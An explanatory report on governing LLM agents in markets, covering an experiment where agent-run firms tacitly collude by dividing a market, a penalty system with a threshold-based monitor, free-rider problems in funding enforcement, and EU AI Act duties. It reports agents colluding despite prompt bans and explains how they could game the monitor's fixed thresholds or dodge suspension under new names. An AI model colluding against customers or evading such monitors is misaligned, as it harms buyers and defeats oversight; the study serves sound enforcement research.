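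Two language-model agents each ran a firm that could make two products. Each round, they chose how much of each product to make, up to a limit of 100 units per firm. They saw the results of up to 30 earlier rounds and kept notes on their strategy, but could not send each other messages. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit.

The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes only one product and faces no competition for it. Suppose each product's price is $100 minus $1 for every unit of it the two firms make. The first product costs $40 per unit for firm 1 to make and $50 for firm 2, while the second costs $50 for firm 1 and $40 for firm 2.

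| Strategy | Each firm's output | Price of each product | Each firm's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 23.3 units of its cheaper product and 13.3 of the other | $63.33 | $722 |
| Divide the market | 30 units of its cheaper product | $70.00 | $900 |

Dividing the market earns each firm an extra $178 per round, and customers pay more for fewer goods. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which a penalty removes the incentive:

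pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the expected loss from that penalty. If collusion is worth $178 and an enforcer catches it half the time, the penalty must cost at least $356. If the enforcer catches it only one time in ten, the penalty must cost about $1,780.

### The governance graph

The penalties followed a *governance graph*, a public diagram of the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as "active", can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended", and can return to "active" from any of these. The rules were fixed before the first round, and the software could make only the moves in the graph.

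One program, the Oracle, looked for signs of collusion in the public record of quantities and market shares. It used fixed numerical thresholds and no language model. A second program, the Controller, applied the penalties and logged each one with its evidence:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice with no cost |
| Fine | 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, depending on the level, with a minimum of $200 |
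| Suspension | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds |
| Credit | Earned after two rounds of improvement; lowers the fine by one level |

Before each decision, each firm received a notice with its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover. The software never rewrote a firm's production plan. Unless it had suspended a firm, it let the firm act and changed what the action earned, whereas a shield or a safety filter prevents the action itself.

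In the example market, the lowest fine would take $315 of a $900 profit, so it would have to be imposed in at least 57% of rounds to cancel the gain of $178. The highest fine would cancel the gain if it were imposed in 20% of rounds.

### Penalties compared with instructions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with two alternatives. In one, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the other, their prompts contained a ban on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, together with a warning that someone might monitor them. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. There were 90 runs under each set of rules.

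The researchers rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). To set the rating, they compared how specialised each firm was, and how concentrated each product was in one firm, with the levels expected under competition. A complete division of the example market would count as severe.

| Result | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Published penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
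| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban had little effect overall, but with GPT-5 Mini the average rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the rating for all six pairs. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so mixing models did not protect the market.

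The penalties reduced collusion, but every run still showed at least mild signs of it. Over the 90 runs, the software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no enforcement. The software also refused 244 requests for a suspension because the suspected coordination had not lasted long enough.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fines, because firms under the penalty system also received regular feedback and advice to make both products, while firms under the written ban did not. A version with the same feedback and advice but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered.

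The Oracle also monitored specialisation and concentration, the same two features that determined the collusion rating. A firm could therefore learn to avoid the warning signs, for example by making a little of the second product, while prices stayed high. Lower profits suggest that competition increased, but the fines may account for part of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds, and have not yet tested larger markets or firms that can talk to each other.

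In a real marketplace, the operator could deduct fines from sellers' earnings. It would also need to recognise a suspended agent that returned under a new name. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people. Linking every agent to a verified owner would make suspensions harder to evade.

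### Who pays for enforcement?

Detecting misconduct costs money, and everyone in a market can benefit from it without paying. Economists call this the *free-rider problem* and study it with public goods games. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which found that reasoning models became free-riders in such games, gives the standard formula for what player i ends up with:

πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + α × (total contributions) ÷ N

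Each of N players starts with an amount e and contributes cᵢ to a common project. The project multiplies the contributions by α and divides the result equally among all the players.

Suppose that four companies trade through a marketplace and each has $100 that it could spend on a joint fraud monitor. Every dollar spent saves the group $2, so N is 4 and α is 2:

| Companies that pay | Each payer ends up with | Each non-payer ends up with |
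|---|---|---|
| All four | $200 | – |
| Three | $150 | $250 |
| None | – | $100 |

All four companies are better off if everyone pays than if nobody does. But each $100 contribution returns only $50 to the company that makes it, so a company always gains $50 by keeping its money. If all four keep their money for this reason, they have no monitor.

A fine of more than $50 would remove the temptation not to pay if it were sure to be imposed, but someone has to impose it. Suppose imposing it costs $20 and makes the fourth company pay. Each of the other three gains $50, but the one that imposed the fine keeps only $30, so each would prefer to let another do it.

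When agents share a system, each may have a reason in every round to leave its upkeep to the others. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) studies a game in which four agents choose between harvesting a common resource and cleaning it. Cleaning earns an agent nothing, but the resource deteriorates if too few agents clean it.

A marketplace can solve much of the problem by charging every company a fee for monitoring and excluding those that don't pay. This works less well against collusion, because sellers profit from weak enforcement at their customers' expense. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also have little reason to bring prices down, so an outside regulator may have to pay for the monitoring or require it.

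In an open environment, nobody can collect a compulsory fee. Reid and colleagues say the closest model for verifying agents' identities is Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates used for secure web connections. They find no organisation with both the authority and the funding to build an equivalent for agents.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the EU's AI Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. The Act divides duties mainly between *providers* and *deployers*. According to the definitions quoted in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority,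 except for personal, non-professional purposes.

In the server purchase, the software firm that sells the purchasing agent is a provider and the buyer is a deployer. The developer of the underlying language model is also a provider, with separate duties that apply to the model. The supplier's side has its own provider, deployer and model developer, so one sale can involve six companies. How much each company must do depends on what the agent is used for. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk and is subject to far stricter requirements than most sales agents.

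The EU AI Act has no separate legal category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents by early 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act rests on tacit assumptions that roles are clearly separated and that a system's risks stay fairly stable. It also argues that agents widen the gaps in what providers and deployers know about each other's part.

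These assumptions fit poorly when two agents cause harm together. If two sales agents match each other's prices without exchanging messages, each provider can show that its own agent worked as intended, and neither deployer could have inspected the other's agent. Competition law may apply, but it has traditionally focused on agreements between firms, which are hard to prove when the only evidence is similar prices.

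Private customers create another gap, because someone who sends a personal shopping agent to negotiate with a shop is not a deployer under the Act. Only the providers have duties on that side of the deal. Companies may try to settle responsibility through their terms of use instead. *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung* (Digitalisierung & Recht), an article on a German legal blog, describes how xAI does this in the United States with Grok Bot, an agent that has made phone calls for its users since November 2026. The terms name the user as the caller and make them solely responsible for the call.
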